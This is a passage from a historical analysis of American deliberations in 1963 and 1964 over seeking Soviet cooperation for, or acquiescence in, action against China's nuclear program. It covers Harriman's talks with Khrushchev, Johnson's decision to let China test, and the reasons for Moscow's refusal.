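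Senior officials met on 13 June and spent more time on the non-proliferation pact than on any other proposal. Harriman was not hopeful. He said that if they expected the Soviets to reject the pact, they should either stay at home or treat the trip as a propaganda exercise.

On 21 June Kennedy asked at a White House meeting how to handle China in the Moscow talks. Foster, the arms control director, answered that Washington and Moscow could deal with China if they worked together, "even if it required an accidental drop" on its nuclear plants. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the remark in his diary. The State Department left out the words about the drop when it published the entry, and they became public only after a new review at the Department of Energy. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that posted the passage, takes "drop" to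 mean a bombing and wonders how anyone could have staged such an accident in the interior of China, a problem Foster may not have considered.

Kennedy was also considering what to give Moscow in return. Apparently at the same meeting, he raised "giving up the MLF concept" as part of a non-proliferation agreement, after Foster mentioned cooperation against the Chinese program. Bundy called the MLF a "bargaining point". Rusk objected at once that it "involved the Allies so deeply" that Washington could not give it up for the time being, and Kennedy let the matter drop.

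In January Kennedy had told the National Security Council to push "hard and fast" on the multilateral plan, partly because it would keep Western Europe somewhat dependent on American power. But he had also admitted that it might never work out. By June he may have been thinking of trading away a plan he no longer expected to succeed.

At the end of June Kennedy raised the Chinese problem with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Macmillan suggested a "joint note with the Russians to the Chinese", a mild form of diplomatic pressure. Kennedy agreed that a test ban would work only if they found some way to restrain China, since the United States would have to resume testing once China tested. The two men also discussed "methods" for preventing proliferation, but the minutes do not describe them.

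On 2 July, before Harriman left, Rostow passed on to him the argument that a small nuclear force might make China more cautious. Johnson, who worked for Rostow, had also made this argument. Harriman's task was to persuade Khrushchev of the opposite, but Khrushchev soon gave him much the same argument as Rostow's.

Harriman stopped in London on 12 July, and Macmillan asked him to stay behind after lunch. *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department* (1963) records their agreement that "Red China" was "so sensitive" that Harriman should raise it with Khrushchev alone, without Lord Hailsham, the British negotiator. This was a sensible way to make a sounding, because a Soviet leader could not speak freely about an ally in front of others.

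### Harriman and Khrushchev

Harriman and Hailsham met Khrushchev in his Kremlin office on the afternoon of 15 July. The meeting lasted more than three hours, and Harriman brought up China even though fifteen people were in the room.

According to the American record, Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev began by refusing any inspections on Soviet territory. The only treaty still possible was a partial ban that did not cover underground tests. The Soviet draft mentioned France, which had nuclear weapons but no delegate at the talks. After some argument, Khrushchev agreed to remove the reference. He would sign even if France did not, but he reserved the Soviet position in case France stayed out of the treaty.

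Harriman said France was not the only other country in the world and asked about the situation in China. Khrushchev looked around the table and asked where China was. He suggested that Harriman go to Beijing, if he could get a visa.

Harriman added that Washington believed no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere. The partial ban would therefore prevent any country that joined from building a bomb. China intended to build one, so it had a reason not to join.

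Towards the end, Harriman tried again. He said that "in all seriousness" he wanted to discuss, before he went home, what would happen when China exploded its bomb. Khrushchev said he would be glad to talk to him but saw no use in discussing "what might happen somewhere". But he did say that the balance of forces would not change, because exploding a bomb was different from producing weapons, as the British and the French had found. He said only the United States and the Soviet Union had "so far" been able to accumulate weapons, and he asked Harriman to note the words "so far".

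Harriman pointed out that Soviet newspapers were full of concern about Chinese views on nuclear war. If those views worried Moscow, he said, Moscow could not object if they worried Washington even more. Khrushchev conceded there were differences, but thought his "Chinese friends" would come to see that the Soviet position was more realistic. Later he laughed and said Harriman wanted to get him expelled from the party, since people could say that a capitalist supported his views, then quickly added that he was joking. Still, he would have been in real trouble at home if his rivals could accuse him of siding with the Americans against China.

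The same day, Kennedy instructed Harriman to impress on Khrushchev that even small Chinese forces "could be very dangerous to us all". Harriman was also to find out what Khrushchev thought about "limiting or preventing Chinese nuclear development" and whether he was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action". The remark about small forces reads like a reply to Khrushchev's point about accumulating weapons. If it was, Kennedy had already seen a report of the first meeting and was asking Harriman to press further after an unpromising start.

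Barber's paper had imagined the two air forces attacking together, but Kennedy asked whether Moscow would act itself or acquiesce in American action.

Three days later, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*, Harriman told Washington that he had raised China with Khrushchev and Gromyko whenever possible, "so far without anything to show for it". He had used the non-proliferation pact as one way to "hammer away at China", but the Soviets kept dismissing it, and he now meant to play down the pact. He expected that if he kept pressing for it, they would bring up the MLF and the American nuclear weapons in Europe, and he would have to retreat.

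Harriman was apparently in no position to offer to give up the MLF. If he had been, a Soviet complaint about it would have given him an opening. Foster's recollection that Kennedy would have traded the MLF for help against China may well be accurate, but nothing suggests that the offer reached Moscow, so Khrushchev cannot be said to have rejected it.

Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda*, was more forthcoming when Harriman asked him, at the American ambassador's residence, how anyone could get China to accept a test ban. Zhukov replied that "all 130 countries" should join the treaty, and that the poorer ones, particularly in Africa, would then put extremely strong pressure on China. Harriman began to suspect that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate Beijing, Moscow's competitor for influence in those countries, but he called this theory "still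 too nebulous" to affect his negotiating. If he was right, Khrushchev was willing to press China through a public treaty while refusing to discuss stronger measures with the Americans in private.

The negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July. Harriman met Khrushchev again on 26 July, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, and cabled his report the next day. Khrushchev gave him several answers at this meeting, which was Harriman's last chance to get one.

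Khrushchev said that he could not agree to isolate Beijing as long as France held out against the test ban. He played down the quarrel with China and rejected Harriman's view that a nuclear China could threaten Moscow. He said that a China with nuclear weapons would become "more restrained", and that in his experience whoever lacked nuclear means "was the one who shouted the loudest".

Eleven days before making his argument about France, Khrushchev had said that he would go ahead with the treaty whether France joined or not. He was treating France's absence as an obstacle to isolating China, but not to signing the treaty. This weakens the argument, which otherwise sounds fair because each side had an ally that would not sign. Kennedy could not remove the obstacle. Macmillan had offered to win France over with some special arrangement, but France stayed out.

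Hughes collected further remarks that Khrushchev made in private that July:

- He was not at all concerned, even if the Chinese exploded a device soon. But he doubted that they would test within a year or two, and he professed not to know how fast they were moving.
- Moscow's differences with Beijing were like Washington's differences with London and Paris.
- If the Americans wanted a more moderate China, they should leave Taiwan, recognise the Beijing government and admit it to the United Nations before it had nuclear weapons.
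- A Chinese bomb would actually help Moscow by strengthening the communist bloc, so that the Soviet Union would have less to do.
- He agreed that it would be good to reach wider arms control before China became a nuclear power, and said his government was trying to keep down the number of nuclear states.

These remarks do not fit together well. A bomb too small to change the balance of forces could hardly have relieved the Soviet Union of much, and a leader who welcomed it had no reason to limit the number of nuclear states. Hughes dismissed the supposed benefit to the bloc as very likely "mere bombast" and noticed that Khrushchev became evasive when asked whether China might aim its weapons at the Soviet Union. The claim that one bomb does not make a great power was old, though. Khrushchev had told his American escort much the same on a visit to the United States in September 1959, so he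 had not made it up to deflect Harriman.

Burr and Richelson do not report that Harriman plainly asked Khrushchev what he would do if the United States attacked the Chinese sites by itself, or that Khrushchev told him. Khrushchev apparently neither consented nor threatened to retaliate. American officials therefore learned that he would not discuss action against China, but not whether he would tolerate it.

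### After Moscow

Washington remained interested after the refusal. On 31 July, days after the last talk in the Kremlin, Kennedy held a National Security Council meeting on "Chinese CommunistIntentions", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that session. William Bundy asked the Joint Chiefs for an air plan the same day. At a press conference on 1 August, Kennedy spoke of a "menacing situation" and said he would like to "take some steps now" to make a fully nuclear China less likely.

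Rusk and Gromyko returned to non-proliferation at the United Nations that autumn. When Gromyko objected to the MLF again, Rusk answered that the Soviet Union "had lost its virginity" by helping China's nuclear program. A few days later he added that a government that had slept with China could not protest when Washington held the hand of "Miss Germany".

On 10 October Gromyko came to the White House. The State Department's record, *Non-dissemination and MLF* (1963), shows that Gromyko himself raised non-proliferation. He acknowledged that an agreement would make China's political situation "more difficult and delicate". No other Soviet official in these conversations came so close to endorsing pressure on China, though Gromyko was still talking about a treaty. When Kennedy asked when China would have the bomb, Gromyko said he did not know, and added that the Soviet Union "did not give anything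 to the Chinese". This was untrue. Khrushchev had admitted in July to limited help before 1960.

Burr and Richelson do not know whether Kennedy took Gromyko aside to ask about joint action. Rusk, three other Americans and Dobrynin were in the room, so Kennedy could not easily have asked in the meeting itself. He was assassinated six weeks later.

### What Kennedy meant by "action"

Historians disagree about how far Kennedy was prepared to go. In 1988 Chang published the first documents on Kennedy's interest in using force, in the article "JFK, China, and the Bomb". He takes the July instruction as an attempt to explore joint action with Moscow, military if necessary, and Burr and Richelson agree. McGeorge Bundy, in a history of nuclear decisions published the same year, wrote that the White House discussions were simply "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Lawrence Freedman, a historian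 of nuclear strategy, argues that Kennedy had nothing specific in mind and was not really pressing for a strike.

Bundy was wrong about the planning. The Joint Chiefs studied attacks on the Chinese plants in the spring of 1963 and had drawn up an air plan by December. Bundy was also not a detached witness, having carried Kennedy's message to McCone, sounded out Dobrynin and discussed commando raids with Chiang Ching-kuo. But he could still be right about intent, because military staffs prepare many attacks that no president means to order.

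Kennedy's own words are the best evidence, but they are vague. Neither the message to McCone nor the instruction to Harriman defines "action". But Harriman was to find out whether Khrushchev would "accept" it, which suggests something that Moscow might otherwise resist. The United States did not need Soviet acceptance to send Beijing a stiff note or to lobby African governments. Bombing or raids from Taiwan would fit the word "accept" much better.

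Foster was more explicit in a 1964 interview, saying that Kennedy would "consider politically dangerous moves" and wanted Soviet help in taking action against China, "if necessary physically". The record of the June discussion supports Foster on the MLF, since Kennedy did raise giving it up. The evidence that Kennedy was interested in bombing depends more heavily on Foster alone. Foster recalled Kennedy mentioning the "anonymous airplane", but the "accidental drop" was Foster's own remark, recorded in Seaborg's diary. By Foster's account, Kennedy was only thinking out loud, and Foster may have remembered those musings as closer to his own ideas than they were.

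In the autumn of 1963, the journalist Stewart Alsop wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the president and his inner circle had "agreed in principle" to keep China from becoming a nuclear power "by whatever means". Alsop had access to Kennedy and his advisers, so someone may have told him this. But no document that Burr and Richelson cite records such an agreement, and that September Kennedy asked Chiang whether the planes for a raid on Baotou would be shot down.

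The documents show that Kennedy wanted to know how Khrushchev would react to American action, that he asked in terms broad enough to include an air strike, and that officials around him were talking about bombing. The claim that he would have ordered an attack if Khrushchev had agreed is an inference, and his caution with Chiang counts against it. Freedman's reading fits the vague wording of the instruction. But Kennedy could have worded it that way even if he took the military option seriously, because he did not have to choose a plan before finding out whether Moscow would stand aside.

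## The last American approach and the decision to let China test, 1964

Lyndon Johnson said nothing in public about China's nuclear program before the test. In private he told Hugh Sidey of *Time* magazine that the country could not let Barry Goldwater and "Red China both get the bomb at the same time". Goldwater was the hawkish Republican Johnson would face in the November 1964 election. Johnson took no position on attacking the Chinese sites until that September.

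### How the question reached Johnson

McGeorge Bundy stayed on as national security adviser and kept the idea under consideration. Early in 1964 he wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Burr and Richelson think he may have favoured only more study. That April he complained about Robert Johnson's view of the threat, which shows that he still took the Chinese bomb more seriously than the State Department's planners did, but not what he meant by the note.

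On 1 May Rusk put a short summary of Robert Johnson's conclusions, including his advice against an unprovoked strike, into the president's evening reading. Burr and Richelson are sure the summary reached Lyndon Johnson's desk. They found no sign that he read the full study of direct action, and the copy in his presidential library has no markings from him or Bundy.

The subject came up more often that summer. McCone told President Johnson on 24 July that he could not predict when China would test, and the Chinese "nuclear danger" was on the agenda for several of the president's Tuesday lunches with his top security officials. Then the satellite pictures of the tower at Lop Nur arrived. On 4 September William Bundy, who had moved from the Pentagon to the State Department, suggested that Rusk hint at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help the Chinese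 foil an attack, frighten other countries, and give Beijing a justification for its bomb.

Rusk and McCone discussed China on 12 September, the day after Dobrynin remarked that the Chinese could test at almost any time. McCone (1964) noted in his *Memorandum for the Record* of 13 September that this remark differed from what Gromyko and Khrushchev had said earlier. Rusk and McCone both thought the rift between Moscow and Beijing was deepening, and McCone mentioned that a Soviet division had moved to the Chinese border. They therefore had some reason to think Moscow might be more willing to talk than it had been in 1963.

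### The meeting of 15 September

Three days later Rusk, McCone, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, met at the State Department. They then took their conclusions to the president at the White House, and he approved them. Bundy wrote the record.

The four advisers opposed an "unprovoked unilateral" American attack. Bundy wrote that they would "prefer to have a Chinese test take place" rather than attack now. The word "now" left them some room to change their minds later, and Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb* describes the strike as only provisionally ruled out.

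They would consider attacking the nuclear plants if the United States and China were already fighting. This came close to Robert Johnson's preference for acting only in response to Chinese aggression, but was looser. "Military hostilities", the phrase in Bundy's record, could include a war that grew out of American escalation in Vietnam, whoever started it.

The advisers were more open to acting with the Soviet Union, and Bundy listed several possibilities:

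- The two powers could warn China not to test.
- They could give up underground testing themselves and "hold the Chinese accountable if they test in any way".
- They could agree to cooperate in preventive military action.

The second idea would have required both powers to give up the underground tests that the 1963 treaty still allowed. This would have made it easier to defend a joint demand that China stop testing altogether. But Bundy did not explain how they would hold China accountable. The proposal was a broader test ban unless they agreed on a penalty, and a military penalty could have led to the same attack as the third idea.

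Kennedy had asked in 1963 whether Khrushchev would accept American action. Bundy's list did not include that question, presumably because the advisers had just decided against the United States acting alone. However, "cooperate" was vague enough to cover a Soviet promise to stand aside.

Rostow had sent all four advisers the April study of direct action, in which Robert Johnson considered Moscow very unlikely to cooperate. They still wanted to find out whether he was right, and asking discreetly would do little harm.

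They also proposed a U-2 flight over Lop Nur to learn how close China was to testing, and agreed that Rusk should soon speak "very privately" to Dobrynin.

### Did Rusk ask?

Nobody has established whether Rusk discussed joint action with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Deborah Shapley, McNamara's biographer, writes that Rusk and Dobrynin did not meet, but Rusk's calendar shows two meetings scheduled in the two weeks after 15 September. Burr and Richelson found no American record of a conversation about joint action, and they think only Soviet archives could show whether one took place.

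The missing record is weak evidence of whether Rusk raised the matter with Dobrynin. An official making a deniable approach might not write it down, and the two men had plenty of other business to discuss. McGeorge Bundy raised the matter himself on 25 September, perhaps because Rusk had not yet done so, or because Rusk had tried without success.

### Bundy and Dobrynin again

Khrushchev had meanwhile given Washington a reason to hope for a better answer. On 15 September, the day of the advisers' meeting, he responded to hostile comments by Mao about Soviet borders in the Far East by saying that the Soviet Union would defend those borders with all the means it had, including "up-to-date weapons of annihilation". Burr and Richelson call this the first Soviet nuclear threat against China and suggest that it may have encouraged Bundy. But Khrushchev was warning China away from Soviet territory,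 which does not show that he wanted to bomb its nuclear plants.

Bundy and Dobrynin had lunch on 25 September and talked for two and a half hours. Bundy said that Washington was ready for a "private and serious talk" about the Chinese bomb if the Soviet government was interested. He had used almost the same words in May 1963, when Dobrynin answered by complaining about the MLF.

This time Dobrynin talked more freely about China. He admitted that the split was deep and blamed it on Mao's "personal megalomania". But he gave no direct reply to the offer and took a Chinese nuclear capability for granted. He said Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance" against either the Soviet Union or the United States. A test would have a psychological effect in Asia, he added, but this did not matter to his government.

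By Bundy's account, he offered a conversation and did not describe a joint warning or a joint attack, so Dobrynin did not turn down any of the options on the advisers' list. But he would have understood roughly what Bundy wanted to discuss, and a government interested in stopping China would have had good reason to ask for details. Dobrynin's frankness about Mao also makes loyalty to an ally a less likely explanation for his answer.

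The State Department was already preparing for the test. That same afternoon Rostow met other officials to plan what Washington should do if China exploded a bomb on or about 1 October, its national day. Rostow told Rusk the next day that they wanted a senior official to say publicly that the United States expected a test (Rostow 1964, *The Handling of a Possible Chinese Communist Nuclear Test*). McCone had already told NATO governments in mid-September to expect one within about 60 days, although his analysts disagreed.

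Whiting indirectly leaked the news to CBS. On 29 September the State Department's spokesman read a statement by Rusk saying that a test might come soon. He hoped that an early announcement would spoil China's surprise and reassure its neighbours.

### Why Johnson held back

The Soviet reply ended the attempt to act jointly, but it cannot explain the decision against a unilateral strike, which Johnson had approved ten days before Dobrynin gave the reply. On 18 September, a week before Bundy's lunch with Dobrynin, Komer also reported that White House staff had told Richard Helms, the CIA's head of covert operations, "to keep his mouth shut" about action against the Chinese sites. Burr and Richelson nonetheless write that the Soviet reply "effectively settled the argument over direct action".

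The election is a more plausible reason for Johnson's caution. He was presenting himself as the candidate of peace, and bombing China would have ruined his case against Goldwater. There is direct evidence that the campaign affected a smaller decision, whether to fly a U-2 over Lop Nur. On 5 October Rusk opposed the flight, and McCone would not recommend it unless the date of the test was very important to the president and Rusk. According to the editors' note to McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* of 5 October (1964), the CIA then told its station in Taipei that the flight was cancelled mainly because of the risk of an incident in the month before the election. Officials who would not take that risk would probably not have approved a bombing raid before the vote. But Johnson won easily in November and still did not attack, so the election can explain his caution only that autumn.

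Johnson's fear of a wider war lasted longer. He was being drawn further into Vietnam and did not want the fighting there to become a war with China. McNamara, by contrast, thought that if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam, the Chinese nuclear plants would be worth attacking too. On 2 November he told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear capability was the greater long-term threat. Robert Johnson had argued in April that adding those plants to a campaign against North Vietnam would make the whole campaign harder to justify. When the president escalated the war in 1965, he deliberately avoided steps that might bring China in.

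The president's restraint also depended on how dangerous he thought the bomb was, which officials were still arguing about in September. At one meeting Henry Rowen, a civilian official at the Pentagon, again raised the idea of a "limited, nonnuclear air attack". He called the consequences of a Chinese bomb over 15 years "horrendous" and suggested that the first Soviet test, in 1949, might have influenced Stalin's decision to launch the Korean War. Rowen also worried that China would share nuclear technology more freely than Washington or Moscow, and said it had already hinted at this to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

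Rostow repeated his view that nuclear weapons made countries cautious. He said that the Soviet Union had advanced less after 1949 than before, and that a nuclear China would have to fear that Americans might be more willing to use nuclear weapons against it in a local war. His Soviet example is questionable, because the Soviet gains before 1949 came largely from the victory over Germany, and the later slowdown may have had nothing to do with the bomb. Rowen's Korean example is no stronger. Rowen's worry that China would pass on technology proved sounder, since China later helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons.

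Lyndon Johnson let his advisers ask Moscow about joint military action, so he must have seen some danger in a Chinese bomb. But he preferred a Chinese test to an unprovoked attack, a choice Kennedy had apparently never accepted so plainly. Burr and Richelson mainly emphasize his aversion to a confrontation with China. The evidence supports them, and that aversion explains his conduct before and after the election. But he could avoid a confrontation only because he thought the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb.

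### The test and the surprise

China exploded its bomb at about three in the morning Washington time on 16 October, according to the White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964). Johnson was in a meeting about Khrushchev's removal when aides brought him the news. He issued a statement that played down the immediate threat and repeated American promises to defend Asian countries. China announced that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons.

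The next day McCone explained to the National Security Council where China could have got the plutonium. According to his own *Memorandum for the Record* of 17 October (McCone 1964), he said that a reactor at Baotou could make about 10 kilograms a year and a larger one near Yumen another 30 to 35, together enough for six or seven crude bombs a year. In fact China had no working plutonium reactor. McCone mentioned Lanzhou, the real source of the bomb's fuel, but thought it would not operate for another two or three years.

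On 19 October Seaborg told congressional leaders that the bomb had probably used plutonium. Evidence from the debris contradicted him later that day, as McGeorge Bundy noted in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). He told the cabinet on 20 October that, "to our surprise", the bomb had contained uranium-235.

This changed American views of how far China had come. William Bundy said it had probably brought forward the date when China would be a full nuclear power. It also raised suspicions about Moscow. Shortly before his fall, Khrushchev had told foreign visitors that the Soviet Union had given China what it needed for a test. Rusk complained to Dobrynin that this statement did not fit Soviet claims to have helped only with peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

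Rusk and Dobrynin had also met on the evening of 20 October. Dobrynin said that China would need some time to become a nuclear power and suggested extending the test ban to underground tests. Polansky, the American note-taker, recorded in *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1964) that Rusk then raised the need for verification and Dobrynin repeated the usual Soviet position. A complete test ban had been part of one option on Bundy's September list, but Dobrynin said nothing about holding China to it.

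The Nationalists on Taiwan reacted much more strongly. Chiang Kai-shek told Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, that "we are the target" and that a promise of American retaliation would be useless once Taiwan had been destroyed. He wanted the means to attack the Chinese plants before they could supply a usable force, but Washington gave him more assurances instead. The Committee on Nuclear Weapons Capabilities' *Informal Minutes of the Seventh Meeting of the Committee on Nuclear Weapons* (1964) record that Rusk was disappointed that other countries had not condemned the test more strongly.

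### The Gilpatric committee

Johnson announced Gilpatric's committee on proliferation on 1 November. Its members included Allen Dulles, a former CIA director, and John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany after the war. They were senior enough that Johnson would have found it hard to ignore a recommendation to attack China.

The committee considered an attack on China as part of a radical program against proliferation. The program also included a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, the withdrawal of many short-range nuclear weapons from Europe, and a blockade of France's test sites in the Pacific. Many American officials and allies would have found these other measures hard to accept for reasons unrelated to bombing China. The committee rejected the whole program.

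The committee gave Johnson its report on 21 January 1965. It still considered proliferation a grave threat and called for an international treaty against it. Johnson restricted the report to cabinet level, partly because the committee had questioned the MLF. The committee also advised him to re-examine American policy on China and to encourage Beijing to join arms control agreements.

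## Why Moscow refused in 1963 and 1964

Soviet officials gave the Americans three reasons for leaving China's nuclear program alone. Dobrynin complained about the MLF, Khrushchev pointed to France's refusal to join the test ban, and both men said that a Chinese bomb would not matter much. Historians and American intelligence analysts have inferred two more reasons that no Soviet official would have volunteered to an American. Khrushchev had reason to fear how his colleagues and other communist parties would react if they learned he was working with Washington against China, and Soviet leaders still hoped to win China back as an ally. The inferred reasons explain the refusal better, although the evidence for them is indirect.

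### The Chinese delegation in Moscow

When Harriman reached Moscow on 14 July 1963, a Chinese delegation had already been there for nine days. Deng Xiaoping, the general secretary of the Chinese party and later China's leader, led the Chinese side in the talks, and Mikhail Suslov, the Soviet party's chief ideologist, led the Soviet side. The historian Vladislav Zubok obtained a transcript from an East German archive and wrote about the talks in "Look What Chaos in the Beautiful Socialist Camp!", an article in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project.

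The two sides took turns reading out long speeches, usually with a day's break between them. On 8 July Deng spoke for five hours. Much of the speech was about Stalin, Poland and Hungary, but he also argued that Khrushchev kept siding with Washington against a fellow communist state. He cited the cancelled bomb agreement of 1959, Khrushchev's warmth towards President Eisenhower that year, and Soviet arms for India during its border war with China in 1962. He said that Moscow wanted a non-proliferation agreement with the Americans to "bind China by the hands and feet". He also quoted Averell Harriman, an American official, who had said the previous December that Soviet policy on India suited Washington.

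On the morning of 15 July, Deng's deputy, Peng Zhen, spoke of "serious disagreements" between the parties and appealed for unity. That afternoon Harriman asked Khrushchev about the Chinese bomb. Zubok writes that if the Chinese had learned of the American approaches, they would have had "deadly ammunition", and most of Khrushchev's colleagues would have thought him compromised. Burr and Richelson similarly think Khrushchev would have found it "politically untenable" to discuss action against another socialist country, however wayward.

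Zubok makes the American approach sound more explicit than it was. He writes that Harriman raised "joint preemptive actions" and that Khrushchev and Gromyko "brushed subject off". But Harriman used that phrase about the non-proliferation pact, and no surviving report shows him proposing an attack. Khrushchev could still have seen the danger in Harriman's questions, since Deng had just cited a remark about India as evidence of collusion.

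### What a leak could have done

Khrushchev had good reason to worry that Chinese criticism could hurt him at home. Shen and Xia trace his nuclear aid to China in the 1950s to his need for Mao's support against rivals in Moscow. Those rivals were gone by 1963, but other colleagues removed him in October 1964. Alexander Shelepin, a former head of the KGB, told them that Khrushchev had been reckless to send missiles to Cuba and had then capitulated, which was almost word for word what Deng had said about the crisis. The leaders dropped this charge before the larger party meeting because it would have implied that the Chinese had been right. Suslov, who had earlier praised Khrushchev to Deng, led the criticism of him at that meeting.

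This shows that Khrushchev's colleagues knew the Chinese charges and were willing to use them, though not that he fell because of China. Secret talks with Washington about attacking a communist country would have been a more serious charge than anything on Deng's list.

The quarrel with China also helped Khrushchev in some ways. Georgi Arbatov, who assisted the Soviet delegation in July 1963, recalled that it weakened Stalin's admirers in Moscow between 1962 and 1964. By defending Soviet policy against Beijing, reformers could raise subjects that had become taboo. Khrushchev could therefore argue publicly over doctrine as a defender of his own party, but he could not have justified helping the Americans bomb Lanzhou in the same way.

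Other communist parties were also watching how Moscow dealt with China. At a conference in Moscow in November 1960, with delegates from 67 countries, Deng attacked Khrushchev, and many parties spoke in support of the Soviet side and begged the Chinese not to break up the movement. Khrushchev had this majority partly because China seemed to be the one causing the split. That autumn Deng had asked the Soviet negotiators whether they would count on Eisenhower, the Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru, or China if they were in trouble. Frol Kozlov, Khrushchev's deputy in the party, answered that the Soviet Union would defend China against attack with every means it had.

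Soviet officials were still making this argument while Deng was in Moscow in July 1963. Yuri Andropov, who later led the Soviet Union, reminded the Chinese of Khrushchev's 1958 warning to Eisenhower that an attack on China would count as an attack on the Soviet Union. If Moscow had stood aside while American bombers destroyed China's nuclear plants, East European governments might have questioned Soviet promises to protect them.

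Moscow also regularly told Beijing about its negotiations with the West. In the letter of June 1959 that withheld the model bomb, published by the Wilson Center (1959), Soviet leaders described the progress of the Geneva test-ban talks and the compromise on inspections they had accepted. In April 1962 the Soviet ambassador briefed Deng on Gromyko's talks with Rusk about Germany. Four months later Moscow told Beijing it was interested in a non-proliferation agreement. Khrushchev could hardly have reported a discussion of bombing Baotou, so he would have had to hide it.

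Andropov complained that Beijing, for its part, had for several years told Moscow nothing about its talks with American diplomats in Warsaw, which had run to more than a hundred meetings. At the 116th, on 7 August 1963, the Chinese envoy said that nuclear powers could use the new test-ban treaty to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963). Moscow had made no secret of negotiating that treaty, and any country could join it. Beijing would surely have reacted more strongly to a secret understanding about its own nuclear plants.

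### Hope of getting China back

The Soviet party had proposed the July talks in a letter of 21 February 1963, and Zubok thinks its leaders had illusions about what talks could achieve. American analysts did not regard the split as complete either. *The State of Sino-Soviet Relations at the New Year*, a CIA study from the start of that year, judged an open break between the parties probable "sooner or later" but did not estimate when.

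By mid-July, Soviet leaders probably had little hope of a quick reconciliation. On 13 July Boris Ponomarev, another Soviet delegate, told the Chinese that they had come to dump a load of dirt on their hosts. The next day the Soviet party published an open letter attacking Beijing while Deng was still in Moscow. When the talks adjourned on 20 July, the two sides agreed to meet again, but within two weeks China was publicly attacking the test ban. Khrushchev would not have agreed to the ban if his main aim had been to placate Mao.

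The hope that relations would improve after Mao probably lasted longer. In September 1963 Hughes told Rusk that the Soviets were probably counting on a change of leadership in Beijing, "by natural or other causes", to ease the conflict. He thought Khrushchev sincerely saw Chinese extremism as a passing phase, and that abandoning this belief would be "tantamount to giving up his communist faith". This was an American interpretation, but Dobrynin supported it a year later when he blamed the split on Mao's personality. Mao turned 70 in December 1963. If he was the problem, Moscow could wait for him to die, whereas an attack on China's nuclear plants might turn his successors into enemies as well.

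Moscow also had to consider what might replace Mao's government. In *Soviet Military Strategy and the Chinese Problem*, the CIA analyst Halpern (1963) concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to hold back Chinese military power without bringing down communist rule. They had cut aid to the minimum but avoided anything that might cause a collapse, because a neutral or pro-Western China could threaten them even more. Halpern was writing about aid, but the same fear would have applied to bombing. Soviet planners could not know whether an attack would discredit Mao, rally the country behind him or start a struggle for power.

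### Germany before China

The MLF was a genuine Soviet grievance. Harriman recorded that Khrushchev opened the meeting of 15 July by listing four subjects for agreement: a test ban, a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet alliance, disarmament, and a German peace treaty. Khrushchev also suggested controls on the forces stationed in the two German states, and inspectors at airfields, ports and railway junctions to guard against surprise attack, but he left it to Harriman to raise China.

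Soviet arguments about Germany also limited what Moscow could do about China. In a public reply to Beijing on 21 August 1963, the Soviet government said it could not oppose nuclear weapons for West Germany while supplying them to China. This gave Moscow a respectable reason for refusing China a bomb. But if Moscow then accepted the MLF, the Chinese could say that the Germans were getting what it had denied to an ally. Hughes concluded that Moscow could not appear to accept special nuclear arrangements for Germany "without blatant discrimination against China". He therefore expected it to keep insisting that any non-proliferation agreement rule out the MLF.

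This explains Moscow's refusal to sign such an agreement in 1963 better than its refusal to discuss an attack, since destroying the plant at Lanzhou would not have brought West Germany any closer to a bomb. But Washington never offered to trade the MLF for help against China, so nobody found out whether Moscow would have accepted.

### The French excuse

France mattered to the Soviets in the test-ban talks. On 22 July Gromyko raised the question of France in the main session, and Harriman discussed it with him privately afterwards. Harriman reported in *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23* that he had told Gromyko he knew how important this was to the Soviets and that Kennedy was anxious for France to join. He suggested adding a line to the treaty expressing the hope that other countries would sign.

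If Harriman was right that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China, Khrushchev needed France to sign it. With France outside the treaty, China was not alone, and Moscow would have found it awkward to condemn its Chinese ally for staying out while Washington excused its French one.

France's absence from the treaty explains Khrushchev's refusal less well than the other reasons he gave, because it mattered only for pressure through a treaty. It did not stop him from discussing in private what to do about a Chinese test, and it would not have made an air strike any harder.

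### How much the bomb worried Moscow

Soviet officials were fairly consistent about the military threat from China. In the statement of 21 August, Moscow argued that two or three Chinese bombs would only lead the "imperialists" to aim more weapons at China, and that Beijing would do better to spend the money on its people. Hughes also reported that a senior Soviet official had told the Indians to expect a Chinese explosion in late 1963 or 1964, but no missiles or warheads for many years. The official was right about the date. Since Soviet officials told the Chinese, the Indians and the Americans much the same thing, they probably believed it.

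Soviet leaders were still worried about the longer term. Halpern thought their deepest fear was of a powerful neighbour outside their control and armed with nuclear weapons. As evidence, he cited their decisions to deny China advanced weapons, arm India and Indonesia as counterweights, strengthen the border, and train troops in the Far East to fight Chinese forces. Hughes suspected that Soviet leaders might even "dread" a Chinese bomb and were hiding how they felt.

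These two judgments are consistent if Moscow thought the danger serious but many years away. It could then rely on slow methods, and by 1963 it had used most of them. Hughes wrote that, short of drastic measures, the Soviets had already done almost everything they could to hold back the Chinese program. The main step left was to stop their remaining trade with China, including oil, and persuade the rest of the bloc to do the same. But trade had already fallen so far that a boycott might have brought Moscow more blame than results.

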